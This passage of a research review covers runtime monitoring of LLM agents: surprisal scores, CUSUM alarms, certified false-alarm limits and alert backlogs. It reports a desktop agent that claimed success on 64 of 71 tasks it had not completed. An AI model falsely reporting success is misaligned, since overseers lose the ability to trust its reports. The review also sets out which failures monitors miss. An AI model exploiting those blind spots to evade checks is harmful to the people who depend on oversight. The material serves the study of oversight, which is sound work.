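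*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about whole runs. A preliminary test used τ²-bench, in which an agent provides customer service to a simulated user and can look up and change records. The researchers had Qwen3.5-27B handle airline and retail requests, then checked whether the probability of the text it wrote distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

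The AUROC was 0.205 for airline requests and 0.301 for retail. Both values are far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, although Ma and colleagues describe them as close to it. The airline domain has only 50 tasks, but if the agent attempted each once and failed half of them, a useless score would typically fall within about 0.08 of 0.5. A random score in the same test had an AUROC of 0.441. An AUROC of 0.205 means that in about four out of five comparisons between a failed run and a successful one, the agent appeared more confident in the failed run. An alarm triggered by low probability would therefore have gone off mostly during successful runs.

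In the main experiment, the same score for the same model on τ²-bench had an AUROC of 0.547. Ma's team doesn't explain the difference. Combining several domains could account for some of it. A score entered with the wrong sign would produce values below 0.5, but correcting the sign gives 0.795 and 0.699, which don't match 0.547 either.

The main experiment covered six models and added two benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and GAIA, which tests general assistants on questions that require several steps and tools. The table gives the AUROC of sequence probability for detecting failed runs.

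| Model | τ²-bench | Terminal-Bench | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 0.827 | 0.740 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.701 | 0.580 | 0.854 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.644 | 0.610 | 0.534 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.547 | 0.541 | 0.611 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.488 | 0.299 | 0.605 |

The same calculation detects failures well for one agent but ranks failures and successes in the wrong order for another, even on the same tasks. GPT-OSS-120B solved only about 8% of the terminal tasks in a related test, so its 0.299 may depend on very few successes. But the differences between models on τ²-bench are also large. Developers therefore can't assume that low probability is a warning sign. They would need labelled runs of their own agent on their own tasks to find out whether the score predicts failure, and whether high or low values indicate it.

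Oh and colleagues found results near the bottom of this range. They ran two larger models once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, and averaged the surprisal of everything the agent wrote. For GPT-4.1, the AUROC was 0.597 on retail and 0.624 on telecom. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 0.469 on retail and 0.645 on telecom, but the telecom figure means little because the model failed only four of those tasks. Asking the models to state their confidence did not clearly help, with AUROCs between 0.523 and 0.685.

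### Why surprisal stays low in a loop

A failing agent can look confident because it is repeating itself. When an agent sends the same search query for the fifth time, its context already contains four copies, so each token of the fifth is easy to predict. Suppose a successful run has ten varied steps that average 0.5 bits per token, while a failed run has three such steps followed by seven repetitive ones that average 0.05 bits per token. If all steps are equally long, the failed run averages 0.19 bits per token, which makes the agent look far more confident than in the successful run.

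This may partly explain the reversed rankings. Ma's team identified the most abnormal step in each failed run, and those steps had an average repetition score of 0.98. Repetition was probably one of the criteria for abnormality, so we can't tell from this average how many failures involve loops.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, designed a score for failures that surprisal misses. They first calculate the average surprisal $U_t$ of the informative words at each step, leaving out common function words, very predictable tokens and numbers. They then add three measures based on embeddings:

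- $D_{\text{rep}}$ is high if the agent's message closely matches one of its recent messages in both meaning and vocabulary. Requiring both avoids penalizing an agent that works through a list of different orders.
- $D_{\text{tool}}$ is the difference in meaning between a command and the tool's response.
- $D_{\text{user}}$ is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply.

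The risk of a step is the largest of the four, after weighting:

$$r_t = \max\{U_t,\; \alpha D_{\text{rep}},\; \beta D_{\text{tool}},\; \gamma D_{\text{user}}\}$$

When the agent is stuck in a loop, $U_t$ may be close to zero, but $D_{\text{rep}}$ is close to one and determines the result. The score for the run combines the worst step with the average of the worst few, so that one serious breakdown isn't averaged away by many ordinary steps.

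On three τ²-bench domains with three models, TRACER's AUROCs ranged from 0.673 to 0.809, compared with 0.468 to 0.649 for entropy. Tayebati's team did not test $U_t$ alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from detecting loops and how much from leaving out uninformative words. When Ma and colleagues ran TRACER's published code on their own six agents, its advantage was smaller. On τ²-bench, it beat entropy for five of the six, usually by less than 0.04, and did worse than entropy for Gemma4-31B.

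TRACER also seems to give early warnings. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, it flagged 97% of failed runs within the first fifth of the run. But its AUROC on those tasks was only 0.673. If the early alarm ranks runs no better than the final score does, catching 97% of failures means also flagging at least 31% of successes.

Leaving out numbers is a more specific weakness, because the changed bank account in the invoice example is the only sign of fraud. The omission makes sense in a conversation about phone contracts, where account numbers would add a lot of meaningless surprisal. Keeping numbers wouldn't necessarily expose the fraud, because averaging can hide a single token. If one wrong digit in a 200-token message has a surprisal of 4 bits, it raises the average by 0.02 bits.

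RUPA, a method from Ma's team, passes uncertainty from earlier steps to later ones that depend on them, through links weighted by type. A link has a strength of 0.95 if the later step repeats the earlier one, 0.85 if it responds to an error message, and 0.35 if it merely comes next. Links also weaken by 20% for each step of distance. A step's risk is its own entropy plus the uncertainty it inherits, so a very confident message can still get a high score if it builds on a failed search.

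Averaged over the three benchmarks, RUPA's AUROC was 0.03 to 0.11 higher than that of sequence probability for all six models, and 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of the best competing method. Replacing the links with random ones reduced its average AUROC for MiniMax-M2.7 from 0.718 to 0.681, so the links seem to contain useful information. RUPA's AUROC still varied between models. It was 0.892 for Gemma4-31B on GAIA and exactly 0.5 for GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench.

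Even a weak score can help when it is used only to choose between alternatives, which doesn't require a person to respond to an alarm. When GPT-OSS-120B sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest RUPA score, it solved 20% of the terminal tasks, compared with 8% when it chose at random and 11% when it used entropy.

### Surprise at users and tools

All of these scores depend mainly on what the agent writes. The original proposal concerned surprise at the world, which corresponds to the observation terms in a run's surprisal. Oh and colleagues examined these terms on τ²-bench, where another language model plays the user, so the agent's surprise at each message can be compared with the probability the simulated user assigned to that message.

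The agent's probabilities for the user's messages differed greatly from the simulated user's own. One likely reason is that the simulated user has private instructions. If these include returning a pair of blue shoes, a message about blue shoes is almost certain for the user but quite surprising to the agent. The agent's surprise then reflects its normal ignorance of what a customer wants, so an alarm would need to subtract the surprise expected from a normal customer. A third language model, instructed to predict the next message as an impartial observer, came closer to the user's probabilities in many cases. Oh's team didn't test whether surprise at observations predicts failure, which would be the most useful result.

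They also argue that adding up surprise counts useful information as a problem. A customer's booking reference adds 31 bits to the total, but it also identifies the booking to change. They propose subtracting the information gained whenever the agent asks a relevant question or looks something up. This seems sensible, but they present it as a sketch, and the information gained from free text is difficult to estimate.

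In *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, Custers and Aslansefat (2026) indirectly test whether bad input makes agents less confident. Four agents prepared insurance data, built a model to predict claims, reviewed it and explained it. The researchers turned the average token probability of each agent's output into a confidence score and combined the scores into one for the whole workflow. They ran the workflow ten times on the original data and once on each of 20 datasets with deliberate problems, such as missing values or false claim numbers.

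| Language model | Confidence, original data | Confidence, altered data | Problems detected by the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.735 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.557 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.601 | 0.583 | 90% |

Altering the data hardly changed the confidence scores, even for Qwen2.5, whose agents flagged most of the problems. Its confidence was 0.607 on the dataset with the most severely falsified claim numbers, slightly higher than on the original data. In a separate comparison, raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) from 0.2 to 0.7 lowered the estimated chance of a successful workflow from 87% to 59%, so the score was far more sensitive to this setting than to corrupted data. The agents' written reviews were clearly better than their token probabilities at detecting the corruption, although these are small, old models, and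 the confidence scores of newer ones might react more strongly.

### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated runs

Even if the probability of success at every step is calibrated, multiplying these probabilities can give the wrong chance that the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show that the product can be too low or too high. Suppose an agent has to complete two steps and each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives 0.25, but the true chance of completing the run is 0.5 if both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

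In general, for two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes,

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The confidence scores contain no information about $\rho$. The result assumes that a run fails if any step fails, which isn't true of an agent that can correct its mistakes.

Lin's team measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase the remaining distance to the goal, which a planning program calculated. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of making no mistakes in those steps, but 62% of runs had none. The actual share was higher because mistakes clustered in the same runs, which left more runs without any.

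Overconfidence at each step has the opposite effect, which can easily be larger. If an agent reports 95% confidence at each of ten steps but is right only 85% of the time, multiplying the reported confidences gives a 60% chance of success, while multiplying the true rates gives 20%.

The team also asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. These stated probabilities had problems similar to those of token probabilities. The Qwen agent was underconfident by 12 percentage points during the first ten steps and overconfident by 42 points during the last ten of the 50 steps it was allowed. Averaging over all steps would hide much of this. The table shows how well three scores predicted the outcome of a run, measured by AUROC.

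| Score | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that the task will succeed | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| Product of stated confidence in each step | 0.732 | 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken so far | 0.755 | 0.768 |

Step count predicted failure best for both agents, because successful runs ended early and failing ones continued toward the limit. The Llama agent's forecasts were worse than chance, since it tended to forecast higher chances of success in the runs that failed. Neither result held for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions that took it about three steps. There, step count had an AUROC of 0.495 and the model's stated confidence ranked runs better, though it was still overconfident.

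In the ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first mistake came about 35% of the way through for the Qwen agent and 20% for the Llama agent. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than 10% succeeded, largely because the agents had used up too many of their steps. The best moment for a person to intervene was at the first mistake, when the two agents' average stated confidence in their action was 86% and 84%.

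## Can a monitor that adds up surprise over many steps raise a useful alarm?

After an agent's first mistake, each later step may be only slightly more surprising than normal. A threshold on single steps then misses the problem or, if set low enough to catch it, fires constantly. A monitor that keeps a running total of surprise can detect a small excess if it persists.

### Adding up small excesses

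The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for quality control in 1954. Let $z_t$ be the surprise at step $t$, in standard deviations above its normal average. The running total is

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0$$

where $k$ is the excess to ignore at each step. The alarm goes off when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4, and something goes wrong at step 4.

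| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise $z_t$ | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Running total $C_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

No step reaches two standard deviations above normal, so an alarm set at three for single steps would not go off. An alarm on the running total goes off at step 8, the fifth step of the problem.

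The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal stretch can't hide a later problem. Without this floor, 100 normal steps would take the total to about −50, and the monitor would need many surprising steps to return to zero. A smaller excess takes longer to detect. With a steady excess of 1, the total reaches the threshold in 8 steps. With an excess of 0.6 it takes 40 steps, and with an excess below 0.5 it may never reach the threshold.

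*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends treating the monitoring of deployed language models as this kind of trade-off between false alarms and delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an example within a single answer, where a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the start of a hallucinated passage. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that scored each token separately took 31. These delays exclude passages that the detectors missed.

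### A monitor fitted to healthy runs

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested the method on 2,823 runs of language-model agents. The agents used three small open models (two from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 8B) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the tests, Dubey injected a failure at a known step, for example by making a tool return errors.

The monitor turns each step into a list of at least 43 numbers in three channels. One channel describes the text, another summarizes the surprisal of the agent's tokens, and the third records actions, such as which tool the agent used and whether it returned an error. Several networks predict the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Their internal connections are random and fixed, and only the final layer is fitted, using healthy runs alone, which takes 1.7 seconds. The surprise in each channel is

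$$q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_d\left(\frac{\hat{x}^{(k)}_{t,d} - x_{t,d}}{\sigma_d}\right)^2$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and $\sigma_d$ is the usual size of the error in the $d$-th number. Dividing by $\sigma_d$ is a form of precision weighting.

The monitor standardizes $q_t$ and keeps a separate CUSUM for each channel. It raises an alarm when the largest of the three totals crosses a threshold set from healthy runs. The channels are kept separate so that a change in four numbers isn't hidden by averaging over 43. Dubey found that this arrangement mattered more than the choice of network, since a more conventional network with the same arrangement did better than the random network.

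The table shows the range of detection rates over up to nine collections of runs.

| Injected failure | Share of failures detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48–100% |
| Cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% on four of five collections |
| Garbled data from a tool | 5–50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0–20% |

The monitor is much better at detecting changes in what the agent does than in what it has been told. An agent that reads the wrong document usually carries on as normal, so its next step is easy to predict. Dubey added nine features that examine the content of tool results, such as how well a result matches the query. In a pooled test, this raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%, but it didn't help where the corruption left no trace in the text, such as a plausible wrong number with nothing to compare it with. Every monitor based on surprise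 at each step also missed a slow change of goal, presumably because each prediction is based on a history that has already drifted.

The monitor needs time to add up surprise. When a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the monitor's detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than a memoryless detector's. When it continued for three steps or fewer, the advantage was 9 points. This was a serious limitation on AFTraj-2K, a collection from another research group, in which 61% of the failures ended within three steps. The monitor's AUROC there was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms at that rate would have detected.

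Removing token surprisal from the monitor changed its AUROC by 0.000 in the four collections where Dubey tested this. The useful surprise came from the agent's behaviour and its tools' responses, which fits the weak record of token probabilities in predicting failed runs. Developers can therefore use such a monitor with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

### Recalibrating for every agent

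Dubey calibrated the monitor on an agent using Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to one using Llama 3.1 8B with the same tasks, tools and kinds of failure. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor fired in 75% of healthy runs, mostly because it was detecting the change of model. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

This is OOD detection working as designed, but it's useless for oversight. After updating the model, an operator would get an alarm in three out of four healthy runs until someone had collected enough healthy runs of the new model. Collecting them takes little compute, but someone has to confirm that they are healthy when the agent's behaviour is least familiar.

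Failures that arose on their own were harder to detect than injected ones. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a high temperature without injecting anything, and 11 runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without finishing, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed retrieved material with unsupported claims. The AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42. With so few runs, a score with no predictive value would typically fall within about 0.11 of 0.5, so this is only weak evidence that the monitor ranked failed runs below healthy ones, but there is no sign that it could detect the failures. A running total also has fewer steps in which to grow when an agent stops early. Even after calibration at the same temperature, the monitor fired in 36% of healthy runs.

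### Checking the work directly

A five-line program that checked whether the final step was empty or an unfinished tool call caught all seven runs that stopped early and raised no false alarms. Dubey then compared other simple checks with the monitor on the same runs. One uses the tool results to recalculate a total the agent reported. Another checks whether the agent made every call the task required.

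| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise monitor | 54% | 11 (17%) |
| Check of totals | 60% | 0 |
| Checks of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures from these runs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the monitor. On 120 new runs, however, the unchanged checks caught 54% of failures using totals alone and 93% using both, again without a false alarm in 64 healthy runs. They also worked on Llama 3.1 8B without recalibration. With only 64 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%, which would be too high for many uses. The evidence is stronger for a third check, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can return. It never fired in 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of one kind of corrupted content, almost always within a step.

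These checks require someone to know in advance what correct work looks like, which is much easier for a task that ends in a sum than for one that ends in a strategy memo. But the two invoices that most surprise scores miss are easy cases. A program can compare the bank account on an invoice with the one on file, and search past payments for the same supplier, amount and date, whether or not the agent finds the invoice surprising.

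An alarm can also go to the agent first, rather than to a person. When the agent failed a check, Dubey returned it to the last step where it had gathered facts and told it which check it had failed, but not the right answer. This rescued 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again, and raised the overall success rate from 52% to 73%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, combine simple rules with accumulated evidence. Their method searches past runs for combinations of conditions, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool call failed", that are common in runs needing intervention and rare in others. At each step, it multiplies the evidence $E$ by

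$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}}$$

where $X_t$ is 1 if a rule fires and 0 otherwise, $p_0$ is a reference rate for firing in good runs, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly each step counts. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, each firing multiplies the evidence by 2.32 and each quiet step by 0.85. If the threshold is 10, three firings in a row trigger an intervention, though one or two don't.

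On a set of software repairs, stopping flagged runs saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of delivered results that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%. The false-alarm rate was 13.6%. That may be acceptable for an agent that fails most of the time, since stopping a run usually loses nothing. It would probably be too high for a person supervising a reliable agent.

### Agents that fail and report success

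Asking the agent whether it succeeded would take even less effort, but its answer can be wrong. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) examined this option with an agent, built on Qwen3.7-plus, that operates a desktop computer. The agent averaged 82.9 on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, compared with 72.4 for people. It did not fully complete 71 of the tasks, but claimed success at the end of 64 of them. It never used the command for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls.

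This may be partly because the agent's instructions reserved that command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier step's verdict that the task was feasible. In four runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to that verdict. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, declared failure in 142 runs on the same tasks, but only 45% of its claims of success were correct.

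The team's monitor, CURA, runs outside the agent and adds up six signals with a CUSUM. Two are forms of surprise, both based on successful runs. They are the surprisal of measurements such as a step's duration and output length, and the difference between the next screen and a prediction of it. The other four are how much text the agent writes, how often it uses phrases such as "try again", how widely its visits are spread over different screens, and how many new screens it has reached lately.

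The last signal lowers the estimated risk when the agent reaches new screens, whereas a novelty detector would raise it. New screens can be a sign of progress, since an agent that keeps seeing the same ones is probably stuck.

### What the certificate covers

Kumar and colleagues call the alarm "certified", and the certificate concerns false alarms only. They set aside successful runs that had played no part in building the monitor, then chose the threshold so that

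$$P\big(\text{false-alarm rate} \le \alpha\big) \ge 0.95$$

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs in which the alarm fires at any point, and $\alpha$ is the highest rate the operator will accept. For example, an operator with 100 successful runs can certify a 10% limit only if the alarm fires in at most four of them. If the true rate were above 10%, so few alarms would occur less than 5% of the time.

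With the 10% limit on false alarms, the alarm fired in 6.6% of successful runs and caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end. The certificate covers only the false-alarm rate and doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any failures. It applies only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration. When Claude Opus 5 replaced the model that wrote the agent's plans, the false-alarm rate roughly tripled.

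The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, where the agent often struggled for a long time. It caught 22% of failures in the web browser and none of the five in the media player and word processor. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style. With the right content, the same agent nearly completed the task, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

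In a further test, an alarm brought in Claude Opus 5 to correct the agent partway through a task. Kumar's team reran 70 of the failed tasks with a more sensitive threshold. The alarm fired in 38, and the agent completed 23 of the 70. The agent also completed 23 when Opus 5 planned every failed task from the start. The same threshold raised false alarms in 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when the team reran those with Opus 5 available, eight failed. Two of the eight failed without any intervention, so at least some of the failures were due to chance.

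### How much does length explain?

Failed runs tend to be longer, so a monitor that only counts tokens can score well. Over complete runs, CURA's combined score had an AUROC of 0.828 and the number of tokens written had 0.802, a difference that was not statistically significant. A fairer test compares the alarms during a run, with each set to the same limit on false alarms.

| Permitted false-alarm rate | CURA | Token total | Step limit |
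|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

The percentages are the shares of failures caught. CURA's percentages come from data held out from calibration and the others don't, which puts CURA at a slight disadvantage. Even so, at the 10% setting, CURA caught about five more of the 71 failures than a 40-step limit did.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) centres on this comparison. Its SILENT-Bench collects customer-service runs in which the agent leaves the task unfinished without any error or crash. Counting steps detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.716. Two detectors designed to find loops or unusual sequences of tool calls scored 0.670 and 0.619. An agent that gives up early may never repeat itself, which leaves no loop to detect. A language model asked to judge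 the transcripts scored 0.433.

The best single signal was the distance between the agent's internal activations and their average over successful runs, with an AUROC of 0.787. Each run was scored by its most unusual step, so longer runs had more chances to score high. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC was 0.679. Among failures without even a tool error, it was 0.624. The activations therefore add some information, but developers can read them only if they run the model themselves.

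A reviewer also needs to know where in the run to look. On three of the test sets, a rule that always named the last step found the step labeled decisive in 67% to 96% of failures, more often than any method that read the run. The rule did well because, when no single action had made the goal unreachable, the label went to the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. In the largest collection, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive action in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 the last-step rule did little better than chance.

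In the other 530 failures, a person could still have completed the task after the agent stopped, so a late alarm would be good enough. An alarm about a payment or a deleted file, however, has to come before the action.

### When failures are rare

Benchmarks contain far more failures than most companies would tolerate, so alarms look more reliable in benchmarks than they would be in use. Suppose a group of agents takes a million steps, of which 1,000 need oversight. A detector that catches half of those and falsely flags 1% of the rest raises 500 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is real. It also misses the other 500 steps that need oversight.

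The general formula, which Naagarajan and Streif apply to their own detector, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

The share of a monitor's alarms that are real depends on how often runs fail, as well as on the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. CURA's best combination of signals caught 63% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 10%. About 61% of its alarms were real, because a fifth of the runs failed. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about a quarter of alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and only about 6% if 1% failed.

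Such an alarm may still be worth having. Checking 10,490 of the million steps at random would find about 10 that need oversight, while checking the 10,490 that the detector flags would find 500. If a check costs $5 and corrects 80% of mistakes, as before, checking an alarm is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $130, compared with $6,250 for a random step.

The calculation assumes that reviewers stay alert, but approval fatigue is likely when 19 out of 20 alarms are false. If reviewers caught only 5% of mistakes, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands late in a session, the $130 would rise to about $2,100.

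Review time depends on how much the reviewer has to reconstruct. At ten seconds each, 10,490 alarms take 29 hours to review. At five minutes each, they take 874 hours, or about 110 working days. Flehmig and colleagues argue that an operator can't tell what the consequences will be from an alert about an unfamiliar input alone. They propose a second layer that reveals the system's internal workings, so the operator can distinguish a failure from a successful adaptation. They didn't test the idea, but a good explanation would probably save reviewers more time than a small gain in AUROC would.

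### When alarms arrive together

The average number of alarms per day is also a poor guide to the worst hour. When agents share a model and an environment, the same events tend to produce high surprise in all of them at the same time. Suppose ten reviewers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 1,200 an hour. Normally 300 arrive. If a common cause raises this to 2,000 an hour, the queue grows by 800 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 40 minutes.

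Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests. The backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion.

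In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, and some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, though not all were at dark signals. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders.

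Waymo doesn't say that a surprise score triggered the requests, but an alarm based on surprise would be vulnerable to the same problem. Each car sent requests about its own intersection, although the company could have known after the first few that the cause was a power cut. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in such requests, which directs a person's attention to the surge itself. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This lowers the cars' uncertainty about every dark signal in the area, so the system must still let a car request help at an intersection where it needs it.
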